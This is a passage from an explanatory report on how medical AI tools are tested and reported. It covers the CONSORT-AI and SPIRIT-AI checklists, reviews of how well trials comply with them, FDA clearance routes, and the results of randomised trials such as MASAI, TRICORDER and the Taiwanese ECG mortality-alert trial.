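CONSORT-AI therefore asks authors to report the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors. A performance error is any case in which the system does not perform as expected, from a slight loss of accuracy to a wrong prediction or no output. The checklist places this item under harms, but it also covers errors that hurt no one. If the program misses a cancer and the radiologist catches it, the patient is unhurt, but a hospital that plans to use the program without a radiologist needs to know about the miss. An investigator who examined the four patients with implants might see what they had in common, and the hospital could then send such patients' scans straight to a radiologist.

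This item is weaker than the experts' concern would suggest. Researchers may leave out the analysis if they justify doing so, and a sentence about lack of time or staff would be enough to complete the item. They also decide what counts as an error, so two trials of the same program can report very different error rates. Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to compare error rates between groups of patients, such as men and women, but the checklist does not require it. Cruz Rivera and colleagues did not want to prescribe how researchers run their trials. Still, researchers who leave out the analysis have to give a reason, and a journal's reviewers can decide whether it is good enough.

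### Access to the system

The last item requires authors to state whether and how other people can obtain the system or its code, and on what terms. Without access, independent researchers cannot run the program on their own patients or check whether it fails on people the trial left out. The item does not require authors to release anything, so a company can satisfy it by stating that the code is secret. Readers then know that any repeat of the trial will depend on the company's cooperation.

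### Where the protocol differs from the report

Most of SPIRIT-AI's items are the same as CONSORT-AI's, put in the future tense. The table shows where the two differ in substance.

| Subject | Protocol (SPIRIT-AI) | Report (CONSORT-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence | Published and unpublished tests of the system, or the lack of any | No matching item |
| Version | The version the team will use | The version it used and any change during the trial |
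| Poor or missing input | How the team will detect and handle it | How the team did so, and how much there was |
| Use of the output | The planned procedure | What happened, including departures from the plan |
| Performance errors | Plans to look for them, or the reason for having none | What the team found and how, or the reason for not looking |

SPIRIT-AI's one extra item covers earlier evidence, and the experts added it for safety. An ethics committee reads the protocol before any patient is at risk, so it can still ask whether the system is ready for a trial. Cruz Rivera and colleagues want authors to consider whether the earlier tests involved a similar use, setting and group of patients, and to mention any modifications since. No other item in either guideline deals directly with the earlier steps of the sequence. A team that has completed a silent evaluation and an early live study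 would describe them here, but a team that has done neither can write that no such evidence exists and still have a complete protocol. The committee then decides whether the trial should go ahead.

The row on errors shows how readers can use the protocol to check the report. If the protocol specifies that two radiologists will review every cancer the software missed, and the report contains no such review, readers can ask why it is missing. Without that plan in the protocol, they would have to rely on the investigators' own explanation for not examining the errors.

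### The 2025 revisions

In April 2025, new versions replaced the general checklists that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend, but the AI items are still tied to the old numbering. Six of CONSORT-AI's items belong to item 5 of the 2010 checklist, which covered the interventions. In the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, item 5 covers funding and conflicts of interest, and the interventions have moved to item 13. The AI item on errors belongs to the old item 19, on harms, but the new item 19 covers who could see the randomisation list. Researchers therefore have to work out for themselves where each AI item now goes.

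The new general checklist for reports also overlaps with CONSORT-AI. Any trial report must now describe how people delivered the intervention in practice, which for decision support would include whether clinicians used the advice as planned. It must also state how the investigators defined and assessed harms, and any conditions that sites and the people delivering the intervention had to meet.

The AI items are still needed because the general list does not specifically require trials to report the algorithm's version or the number of scans it could not read. The new item on missing data does not cover these details, since it concerns the analysis of the results. In the lung cancer example, the researchers might know the final diagnosis of all 100 patients, and so have no missing results, even though the software never read eight of the scans.

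The group behind the general checklists plans to work with the leaders of the extensions to align them with those checklists, and recommends using the existing extensions until then. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* cites SPIRIT-AI as one of these extensions. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* names 19 extensions as examples and does not include CONSORT-AI, but its advice to keep using any relevant extension still covers it.

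There was no public sign of a revision by August 2026. The EQUATOR Network, an organisation that promotes good reporting of health research, keeps a register called *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials*. It had no entry for CONSORT-AI, though it listed planned updates for trials of acupuncture and herbal medicine. None of the AI entries in the network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* was an update of either guideline. Work may still have started, since some groups on the register began their projects a year or more before registering them.

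## Are the guidelines followed, and do AI tools pass through the stages before sale?

Few journals require researchers to follow CONSORT-AI or DECIDE-AI, and without such a requirement researchers can ignore them. Following the stages in order is also mostly voluntary. Reports of AI trials still cover many of the checklist items, but they often omit those that would help readers find faults in the software. Most AI devices on sale in the United States have no registered trial that outside researchers can trace.

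### How completely trials report on their AI

*Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) checked 41 trials against 11 of CONSORT-AI's items. None met all 11, and only 13 met eight or more. In 38 trials (93%), the researchers did not assess poor or missing input data. The same number of trials did not include an analysis of the AI's errors, and 37 did not state whether others could obtain the algorithm or its code.

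A later review looks far more favourable. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) examined 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared in September 2020. The median trial met 90% of the checklist, but only ten reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

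The two results are not directly comparable. Plana and colleagues counted perfect reports, whereas the 90% describes a typical report, and a report can score 90% while missing five of the 51 items. Of those 51 items, 37 come from the general CONSORT checklist of 2010 and apply to a trial of any treatment. On the 14 AI items alone, the median was 86%, and six of the 65 reports met them all, which is only slightly better than none of the 41 that Plana and colleagues reviewed.

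The trials also come from different periods. Twenty-five of the 41 appeared before 2021, so few of those could have followed a guideline published in September 2020. Martindale and colleagues left out any trial submitted before that date. Even so, at least three trials are in both reviews, including a Danish one on recognising cardiac arrest during emergency calls.

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial. Thirteen of their trials tested software that looks for suspicious tissue during an endoscopy, and some software of this kind automatically discards images it cannot process. A reviewer could reasonably decide that the item on poor-quality input data does not apply to such software, while a stricter one would mark the report as incomplete.

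Ko and colleagues were stricter still. They reviewed 74 reports of generative AI trials, almost all of them testing language models, published up to April 2026. They derived questions from each item, including eight from the item on poor input, and gave a report credit for an item only if it answered every applicable question. The table shows how much the three reviews differ on the same items.

| Share of reports that met the item | Plana and colleagues | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
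|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of poor or missing input | 7% | 63% | 0% |
| Analysis of performance errors | 7% | 77% | 36% |
| Access to the system or its code | 10% | 42% | 42% |

The two later reviews do agree that few reports met the item on the algorithm's version in full, only 20% in the first review and 23% in the second. A hospital that wants to buy one of these products may therefore be unable to tell whether it is the version the researchers tested.

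Even careful readers disagree about what a report contains. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) rated the same 41 trials again, by hand and with six language models. Their manual ratings agreed with those of Plana and colleagues at a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched the earlier ratings on 86.5% of items, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%. These percentages measure how often a model agreed with people about what was in a report, not how often the trials complied with the guidelines.

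On the item about input data requirements, the six models matched the human ratings only 48.8% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Martindale and colleagues also found this item hard to separate from the one on poor input. Luo and colleagues tested the models in April 2024, and today's models are much stronger, but a stronger model can't resolve the ambiguity in the item itself.

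### Did CONSORT-AI improve anything?

Reports that cite CONSORT-AI score higher. In the review by Martindale and colleagues, the median score was 96% for the ten reports that cited it and 84% for the 41 that cited no guideline. Ko and colleagues found that reports citing it met 64% of the applicable items, while the rest met 47%.

That does not prove the guideline helped, because researchers who choose to use a checklist are probably more careful to begin with. The journal figures support this suspicion. Trials in journals that required the general 2010 checklist, which has no AI items, met 86% of the AI items, compared with 79% in journals that required no guideline. Stricter editors or better-organised research teams would explain the difference. Scores also did not rise over the two years the review covers, but that is a short time for a guideline to spread.

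A journal could test the checklist's effect by sending it to a random half of the teams that submit AI trials. Even that experiment would measure only how complete the reports are, not how well the teams ran their trials.

Better compliance with CONSORT-AI would still leave some gaps in reporting. The checklist does not include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before anyone types a question. Changing those instructions can change the answers, but only 20 of the 74 reports reviewed by Ko and colleagues included them. Reporting was also much weaker for tools used by the public than for tools used by clinicians. All 23 reports of trials with clinicians as users fully explained how the output fed into decisions, compared with six of the 38 with patients or other laypeople as users.

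### Reports of early live evaluation

The evidence on DECIDE-AI is thinner. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of AI that detects glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of DECIDE-AI's generic items but only 30.3% of its AI-specific ones. None described the system's errors, training for its users or how easy it was to use.

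That score is hard to interpret. Nine of the 19 studies appeared before DECIDE-AI, and none cited it. The reviewers also treated a study as live if the patients had given informed consent, but a patient can consent to an eye scan for research that never affects their care. Several studies built or compared algorithms, so they had no users to train. The score may be low mainly because there was little live evaluation to report.

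*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* is a fairer test, because the six studies it covers all used a tool in a clinical setting and compared the results with a control group or usual care. The studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items, though most of the studies also predate the guideline. None reported whether the software, the equipment or the users had made errors, and only one described the users.

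One of the six did survey its doctors. Only a quarter said they used the tool regularly, and another quarter said they seldom used it. Without those figures, a reader might blame the algorithm for a disappointing result that was partly due to lack of use.

### Trials behind the devices on sale

The 2.5% figure that HealthDay reported comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a published paper.

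Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Three more trials measured process outcomes, and the other 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

The true number of trials is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registration numbers from the FDA's published summaries of cleared devices, and searched a database of medical papers for the devices' names. This method misses a trial if the summary omits its number, which is likely if a hospital ran the trial after the product went on sale. It can also miss trials registered outside the United States and papers that do not name the product. Some summaries were not available in full.

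The mix of sponsors also suggests that the search missed some trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, whereas *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found that universities and other non-profit institutions sponsored 83% of AI studies of all kinds in the same registry. Many of those studies concern software that nobody sells, but some probably tested products already on the market.

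*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a separate count, covering 691 devices cleared by 2023. It found prospective data collection for 53 (8%) and randomised trials for six. Prospective data collection is a looser standard than a registered trial, because it may involve only an accuracy test on new patients.

The main conclusion holds despite these doubts. Even if the search by Abulibdeh and colleagues found only a third of the registered trials, more than nine in ten devices would still have no registered trial. Their study does not show that AI devices are tested less well than other medical devices, because it covered only AI devices.

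### Clearance by similarity

Of the 691 AI devices, 668 reached the market through a route called 510(k), which does not normally require a trial on patients. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, meaning that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. The FDA may also ask for test results. A new kind of device with no predicate goes through a different route, De Novo, where the company must show, without such a comparison, that the device is safe and effective. The highest-risk devices need full approval based on clinical evidence.

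The testing behind a 510(k) clearance varies widely. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, manufacturers reported a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of the AI devices in orthopaedic surgery and an analysis of past cases for 68.6%. For the remaining 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to an earlier one.

For many products this is reasonable. One example is software that measures the curve of a spine on an X-ray. The surgeon sees the same X-ray and can repeat by hand any measurement that looks wrong. A few hundred stored images are enough to show whether the software is as accurate as the product it resembles. A trial of whether patients recover better would need thousands of people, might cost more than the product will ever earn, and would probably find no difference. By the time it ended, the company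 would have replaced the version tested, and hospitals would have waited years for a useful tool.

Abulibdeh and colleagues criticise the 510(k) route but accept that trials are costly and that software can become obsolete before a trial finishes. They also point out that the FDA monitors devices after sale, partly through reports that manufacturers must file.

The argument is weaker for software that changes what doctors do. A program that moves suspected strokes to the front of a radiologist's queue also moves other patients back. Tests on stored scans can measure how many strokes it recognises, but not whether doctors treat them sooner or what happens to the patients who wait longer. Small losses in accuracy can also add up over several generations of products. If each new device can be slightly less accurate than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the fifth may be clearly worse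 than the first.

Companies have little financial reason to do more than the FDA requires. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value clearance more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence. A company that runs a large trial therefore pays for it and risks a bad result, while a competitor can sell a similar product without running one.

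They propose three steps instead. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied stored data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care. After clearance, it would have to run a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. This follows the order of drug testing but puts the largest trial after the product goes on sale, which is a sensible compromise if somebody enforces the last step.

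Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the threshold of 500 patients mainly by pointing out that most current trials are smaller, which does not show that 500 is enough. Even 2,000 patients can be too few when the outcome is rare. For example, a trial needs about 4,600 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 2% to 1%.

### What the trial registry shows

Rokach started from studies instead of products, sorting 8,532 AI studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026 into five stages.

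| Stage | What the AI does in the study | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Analyses data that researchers already have | 3,259 |
| Silent prospective evaluation | Runs on current cases with its output hidden | 1,802 |
| Interventional decision support | Gives advice to clinicians or patients | 3,368 |
| Workflow-integrated deployment | Works as a routine part of care | About 100 |
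| Semi-autonomous operation | Adjusts treatment without approval of each step | 6 |

The first two stages make up 59% of the total, so most registered studies could not have shown any effect on care. Rokach classified studies and did not follow individual products, so the figures don't show how many tools move from one stage to the next. They count a tool with three studies three times and include tools that developers abandoned after a single study. Researchers also often don't register work on stored data, so the first stage is probably much larger than the count of registered studies.

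The third stage combines two steps that the guidelines keep separate. It would include both a first live test on 40 patients and a randomised trial with thousands. Across all five stages, 30.5% of the studies were randomised, the median number of participants was 193, and 35% of the studies had fewer than 100. So many of the live studies are probably closer in size to an early live evaluation than to a trial large enough to establish whether patients benefit.

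The stage labels are rough. A language model assigned them from the registry text. It put only six studies in the highest stage, but a separate classification of how independently the AI acts found 184 in which the AI adjusted treatment itself. Rokach considers the higher figure more reliable. The analysis also ranks ear, nose and throat medicine first among the specialties, with 1,994 studies against 1,295 for cancer. This is surprising, because none of the 41 trials reviewed by Plana and colleagues came from that specialty, and it may reflect misclassification.

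Systems that measure a diabetic patient's blood sugar and automatically adjust the insulin dose are one group of tools that has visibly gone through every stage. They are the subject of 125 of the 184 studies. Over more than two decades, their developers went from closely watched feasibility studies to products that the FDA has cleared for use at home. A sensor showed them within hours whether a dose was right, an advantage that most medical AI lacks.

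### A sepsis alert and a prescribing pilot

The Epic sepsis model is the best-known example of a tool that hospitals installed before learning its weaknesses. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplied the model with its software, and many American hospitals were using it before outside researchers published a large test in 2021. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in that test and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues.

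If 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, then at those rates 180 patients would trigger alerts, and only 23 of them would have sepsis. The other 47 patients with sepsis would get no alert. The researchers found this by comparing the model's predictions with patients' records, which did not require a randomised trial. A hospital could have made the same comparison in a silent run before switching the alerts on.

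Those figures do not apply to Epic's current software, because the company reworked the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route, so the maker of at least one such product has had to provide evidence that the product itself is safe and effective.

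In Utah, Nolla Health is introducing a more independent system in steps. Its AI can write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

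The pilot's legal basis is a 12-month agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It includes a safety protocol, relaxes certain rules for the pilot, and states that Utah is not endorsing the product.

The first step resembles an early live evaluation, since a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. It will probably expose common faults. If the AI makes an unsafe choice for one patient in 50, there is an 87% chance of seeing it at least once among the first 100 patients. For a fault that affects one in 500, the chance is only 18%, rising to 63% by the 500th patient. By then, doctors no longer approve prescriptions in advance, so a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the doctor notices.

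That risk is probably acceptable for acne creams, but the same numbers would be much harder to defend for heart drugs. The weekly sample is a slow way to find faults that did not appear in the first 500 patients. If a doctor checks ten prescriptions a week, a fault that affects one patient in 100 will take about ten weeks, on average, to appear in the sample.

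## What have randomised trials of single-purpose algorithms found?

Researchers have published well over a hundred randomised trials of medical AI. Reviews have counted 71 to 77% of trials as successful. Most of the successes were modest, such as a quicker scan or an extra diagnosis. Only a few trials have shown that patients lived longer or avoided serious illness.

### The overall record

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), the newest general review, covers 54 trials of AI in ordinary care from 17 countries, including 17 trials from the United States and eight from China. Forty trials (74%) favoured the AI, nine found no difference, four had mixed results and one favoured the control group. In 22 of the 54 trials, the AI talked to patients or coached them, for example to stop smoking. Another 17 tested AI that reads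 images and body signals, and 15 tested tools that predict risk or recommend treatment.

Five years earlier, the mix of trials was quite different. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) covered 39 trials up to July 2021. Sixteen were in gastroenterology, and most of those tested software that helps doctors during an endoscopy. The AI did better than usual care in 30 of the 39 trials (77%). The tools have changed a great deal since then, but the success rate has hardly moved, which suggests that the rate depends partly on which trials get published.

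None of these lists is complete. Martindale and colleagues used different criteria and found 65 trials from two years alone, 24 of them in China.

Reviews of a single field give more information about outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covered 31 trials on heart disease and stroke, of which 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit. Only three had death, a new stroke or heart attack, or the return of the disease as their main outcome, and all three reported a benefit. The table lists four of these 31 trials, starting with the outcome furthest from the patient's health. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how small or large the true effect could plausibly be.

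| What the AI did | Patients | Main outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found blocked brain arteries on CT scans (US) | 243 | Time from arrival to the start of clot removal | 11 minutes shorter (4 to 18) |
| Found weak hearts from electrocardiograms (US) | 22,641 | New diagnoses within 90 days | Odds 1.32 times as high (1.08 to 1.61) |
| Coached patients with high blood pressure (US) | 297 | Systolic blood pressure at six months | 2.0 mm Hg lower (4.9 lower to 0.8 higher) |
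| Advised doctors treating strokes (China) | 21,603 | New strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths within three months | Rate 26% lower (7 to 42% lower) |

The Chinese stroke trial is among the best evidence that AI advice can prevent serious illness. Ong and colleagues pooled it with two smaller trials of image-reading tools and found a similar benefit, but the result lost statistical significance if they removed any one of the three trials.

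### Why the success rate misleads

A success rate of 74% does not mean that a hospital buying an AI tool has a 74% chance of helping its patients. One reason is publication bias: researchers and journals tend to publish good results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. Suppose that 50 of 100 trials succeed and all 50 are published, but only 18 of the 50 failures are. The published success rate would then be 74%. Nobody knows how strong this effect is for medical AI. Ong and colleagues did not test for it because they had too few trials of any one outcome.

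Many of the trials are also small and local. In the review by Lam and colleagues, 59% took place at a single centre. Martindale and colleagues found almost the same share, and the median trial in their review had 186 participants. A team testing its own software in its own hospital has keen users and familiar data. Small trials that reach statistical significance also tend to overstate the effect. If 20% of control patients have an outcome, a trial of 186 people will reach significance only if the rate in the AI group differs by at least 13 percentage points or so. If the true effect is 5 points, every significant result from a trial of that size will be more than double the true effect.

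All six cardiovascular trials that measured procedure time found that AI shortened it. The time saved probably matters in stroke care, but process outcomes such as procedure time can improve without any benefit to patients.

In 12 of the 54 trials in the general review, the control group received no intervention or went on a waiting list, so even a printed leaflet might have produced better results than the control. Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 trials they reviewed to be at low risk of bias, mainly because doctors and patients usually knew who had the AI.

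A count of successes also weights all trials equally, whatever their size. The cardiovascular review includes a British trial with 1.5 million registered patients, which found no effect, and an American one with 27 patients, which reported a benefit.

### From accuracy to outcome

An accurate model helps a patient only if a clinician sees its output and changes the treatment because of it, and the new treatment works. Suppose that 100 patients on a ward have a dangerous heart condition and the software flags 80 of them. The doctors already know about 50 of those 80. They act on 20 of the other 30 alerts, and earlier treatment saves two of those 20 patients. At the same rates, a better model that flags 90 of the 100 would save less than one more patient. Getting doctors to act on all 30 alerts would help more, saving three patients instead of two.

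A trial that measures only the final outcome can't show which step failed. The trials below also recorded some intermediate steps, and they failed or succeeded at different points.

### Software that knew no more than its users

Prof. Valmed is a language model adapted solely to help doctors make diagnoses. It received the European Union's safety mark for medical products in March 2025. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested it on rheumatic diseases in the ALLIANCE trial, posted as a preprint on medRxiv at the end of August 2026. According to RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), they recruited 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Each physician diagnosed three written cases. The physicians were randomly assigned to a group that could use Prof. Valmed or a group that could use only their usual sources.

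The main outcome was how often a physician's most likely diagnosis was correct. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% after physicians consulted Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% after they consulted the usual sources. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, where 1 means no difference. By a rough calculation from these percentages, the true difference could lie between 14 points in favour of the usual sources and 10 points in favour of the software.

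Prof. Valmed on its own was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it. So the problem began with the model's own answers, which added little to what a doctor could find with an ordinary search.

Physicians took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 without it, which is a useful saving if accuracy is equal. More worryingly, physicians using the software rated their confidence at 57% on average but were right only a third of the time. A doctor who feels sure may not order a test that would reveal a mistake.

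ALLIANCE used only three cases, all from published case reports, and one was Cogan syndrome, a rare disease of the eyes and inner ears. Different cases could have given a different answer. No patient's care depended on the result, so although the trial was randomised, it belongs with in silico evaluation in the staged sequence and can't show what the software would do in a clinic.

### A stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

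In a British trial, the weak point was clinicians' use of the tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms check these recordings for a weak heart, an irregular rhythm or a faulty valve. The researchers randomised 205 general practices, giving 96 the stethoscopes and training while 109 carried on as usual. The main outcome was the number of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records over 12 months.

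The rate in the stethoscope practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no benefit. Low use of the device explains much of this result. The stethoscope practices had 701,933 registered patients, and 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, about one per clinician per month. Fewer than 2% of the patients could have been examined with the device.

Even a very good device would have been unlikely to show an effect at that level of use. About 1.9 per 1,000 patients at these practices were newly diagnosed with heart failure during the year, so 12,725 typical patients would include about 24 new cases. Doubling the diagnoses in that group would raise the practices' total by less than 2%. The patients doctors chose to examine were probably at higher risk, so the gain could have been larger, but the trial could not reliably detect a change of a few per cent.

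In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, a news report from Imperial College London, Medcalf emphasises a more encouraging comparison, in which patients examined with the stethoscope were nearly twice as likely to get a new diagnosis of heart failure as those who were not. But patients were not selected for examination at random. Doctors are more likely to use a heart-testing device on breathless patients, who have more heart failure with or without AI. Kelshiker and colleagues report that the link persisted in an adjusted analysis, but such an analysis can account only for recorded differences between patients.

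*Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, the 2022 accuracy study in London, obtained usable recordings, with minimal training, from at least 93% of patients. It suggested that clinicians might keep using the device because they were already familiar with stethoscopes. Medcalf reports that in the later trial, use declined at some practices because the device added steps and connected poorly with the electronic records. An early live evaluation that counted uses per doctor for three months might have found this decline in ten practices instead of 96.

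The trial was partly meant to find out whether doctors would use the stethoscope. The protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER): design and rationale*, left use to each clinician's discretion. The result is therefore good evidence about the effect of handing out stethoscopes with some training, but weak evidence about how patients fare when their doctors use them.

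### Alerts that may have prevented deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an AI alert at two hospitals in Taiwan, with 15,965 patients under 39 physicians. The model estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, physicians received the AI's report, and a warning if the patient's risk score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About one patient in ten scored that high. The control group received conventional care.

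Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, against 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people die over time, was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99), meaning the death rate was 17% lower in the alert group. That group had about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, though the interval ranges from about 13 fewer to almost no difference.

When the trial appeared, the cardiologist Eric Topol had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, and none had deaths as its main outcome. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other trial in its field whose main result was a reduction in deaths.

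The alerts seem to have worked by changing the care physicians gave. The benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and these patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. This pattern makes the trial's result more credible, because an alert should have its effect among the patients it flags.

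But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the alerts saved lives. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That is a large fall, but it rests on few deaths. With about 800 high-risk patients in each group, it amounts to roughly 18 fewer cardiac deaths. Across the whole trial, the alert group had about 56 fewer deaths of all kinds, so most of the difference must have come from other causes. An alert could plausibly make a doctor look again at a patient with an infection, but it is harder to predict whether such a general effect would occur in another hospital.

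Thirteen of the researchers may also profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals. None of this makes the result wrong, but it is a good reason for a different team to repeat the trial elsewhere, especially as the upper end of the interval nearly reaches 1.

Another Taiwanese trial shows that diagnosis can improve without changing the outcome. An AI read the electrocardiograms of 13,631 patients for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. The review by Ong and colleagues reports that new diagnoses within 30 days were 1.50 times as frequent in the AI group (1.11 to 2.03). Yet *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, the trial's own report, found that almost the same proportion of patients had a heart ultrasound in each group, 17.1%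 with AI and 17.3% without. The AI seems to have made scanning more efficient by helping doctors choose the right patients.

Deaths within 30 days did not fall (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). Drugs for a weak heart take time to work, so a month was probably too short to tell whether the extra diagnoses helped.

### MASAI and the cancers between screenings

The largest trial of an image reader, MASAI, took longer to produce a result. It was run in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, a breast X-ray taken to look for cancer. The trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual double reading.

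In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the scores, and for the three highest scores the software also marked suspicious areas. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Each radiologist rolled a die to decide which trial group's mammograms to read in a session.

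The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. If single reading missed more cancers, many of them should later appear as interval cancers, but the researchers would have to wait two years to count them. During that time, thousands of women would be screened by a method that might be worse.

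The investigators planned a safety analysis after the first 80,000 women and set a minimum in advance of more than 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group. The rate was 6.1 (5.4 to 6.9), compared with 5.1 in the control group, and the trial continued. In both groups, 1.5% of women were called back for tests and turned out not to have cancer. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group.

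That limit was lenient. Screening could have found a third fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group and still passed, so the analysis could rule out only a severe drop in detection. Lång and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2023 that hospitals short of radiologists could consider adopting the procedure, more than two years before the results for the main outcome were available.

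*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) then reported on the cancers found in the whole trial. According to a Scimex press summary, *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*, detection was 29% higher with AI.

The results for interval cancers came last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the criterion.

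The trial shows that radiologists using AI can do little more than half the usual reading without a large rise in missed cancers, which is valuable for a health service short of radiologists. It does not establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses that the press summary attributes to AI, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The benefit of finding the extra cancers at screening is less clear. Gommers and colleagues give the sensitivity of screening as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Together with the rates of interval cancer, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That is 76 more, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that AI caught more than two years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. Others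 may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman and she has surgery she didn't need. In the safety analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never spread.

Sensitivity can't distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. The next round of screening could help, because if AI found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer left to find.

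MASAI is a good model of staged disclosure. The protocol and analysis plan were public, the safety limit was fixed beforehand, and the first report made clear that the main outcome was still to come. But the setting was narrow, with sixteen radiologists at one centre reading all the mammograms, which all came from one make of machine, and the final result did not appear until almost five years after the first woman joined.

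### More polyps, but fewer cancers?

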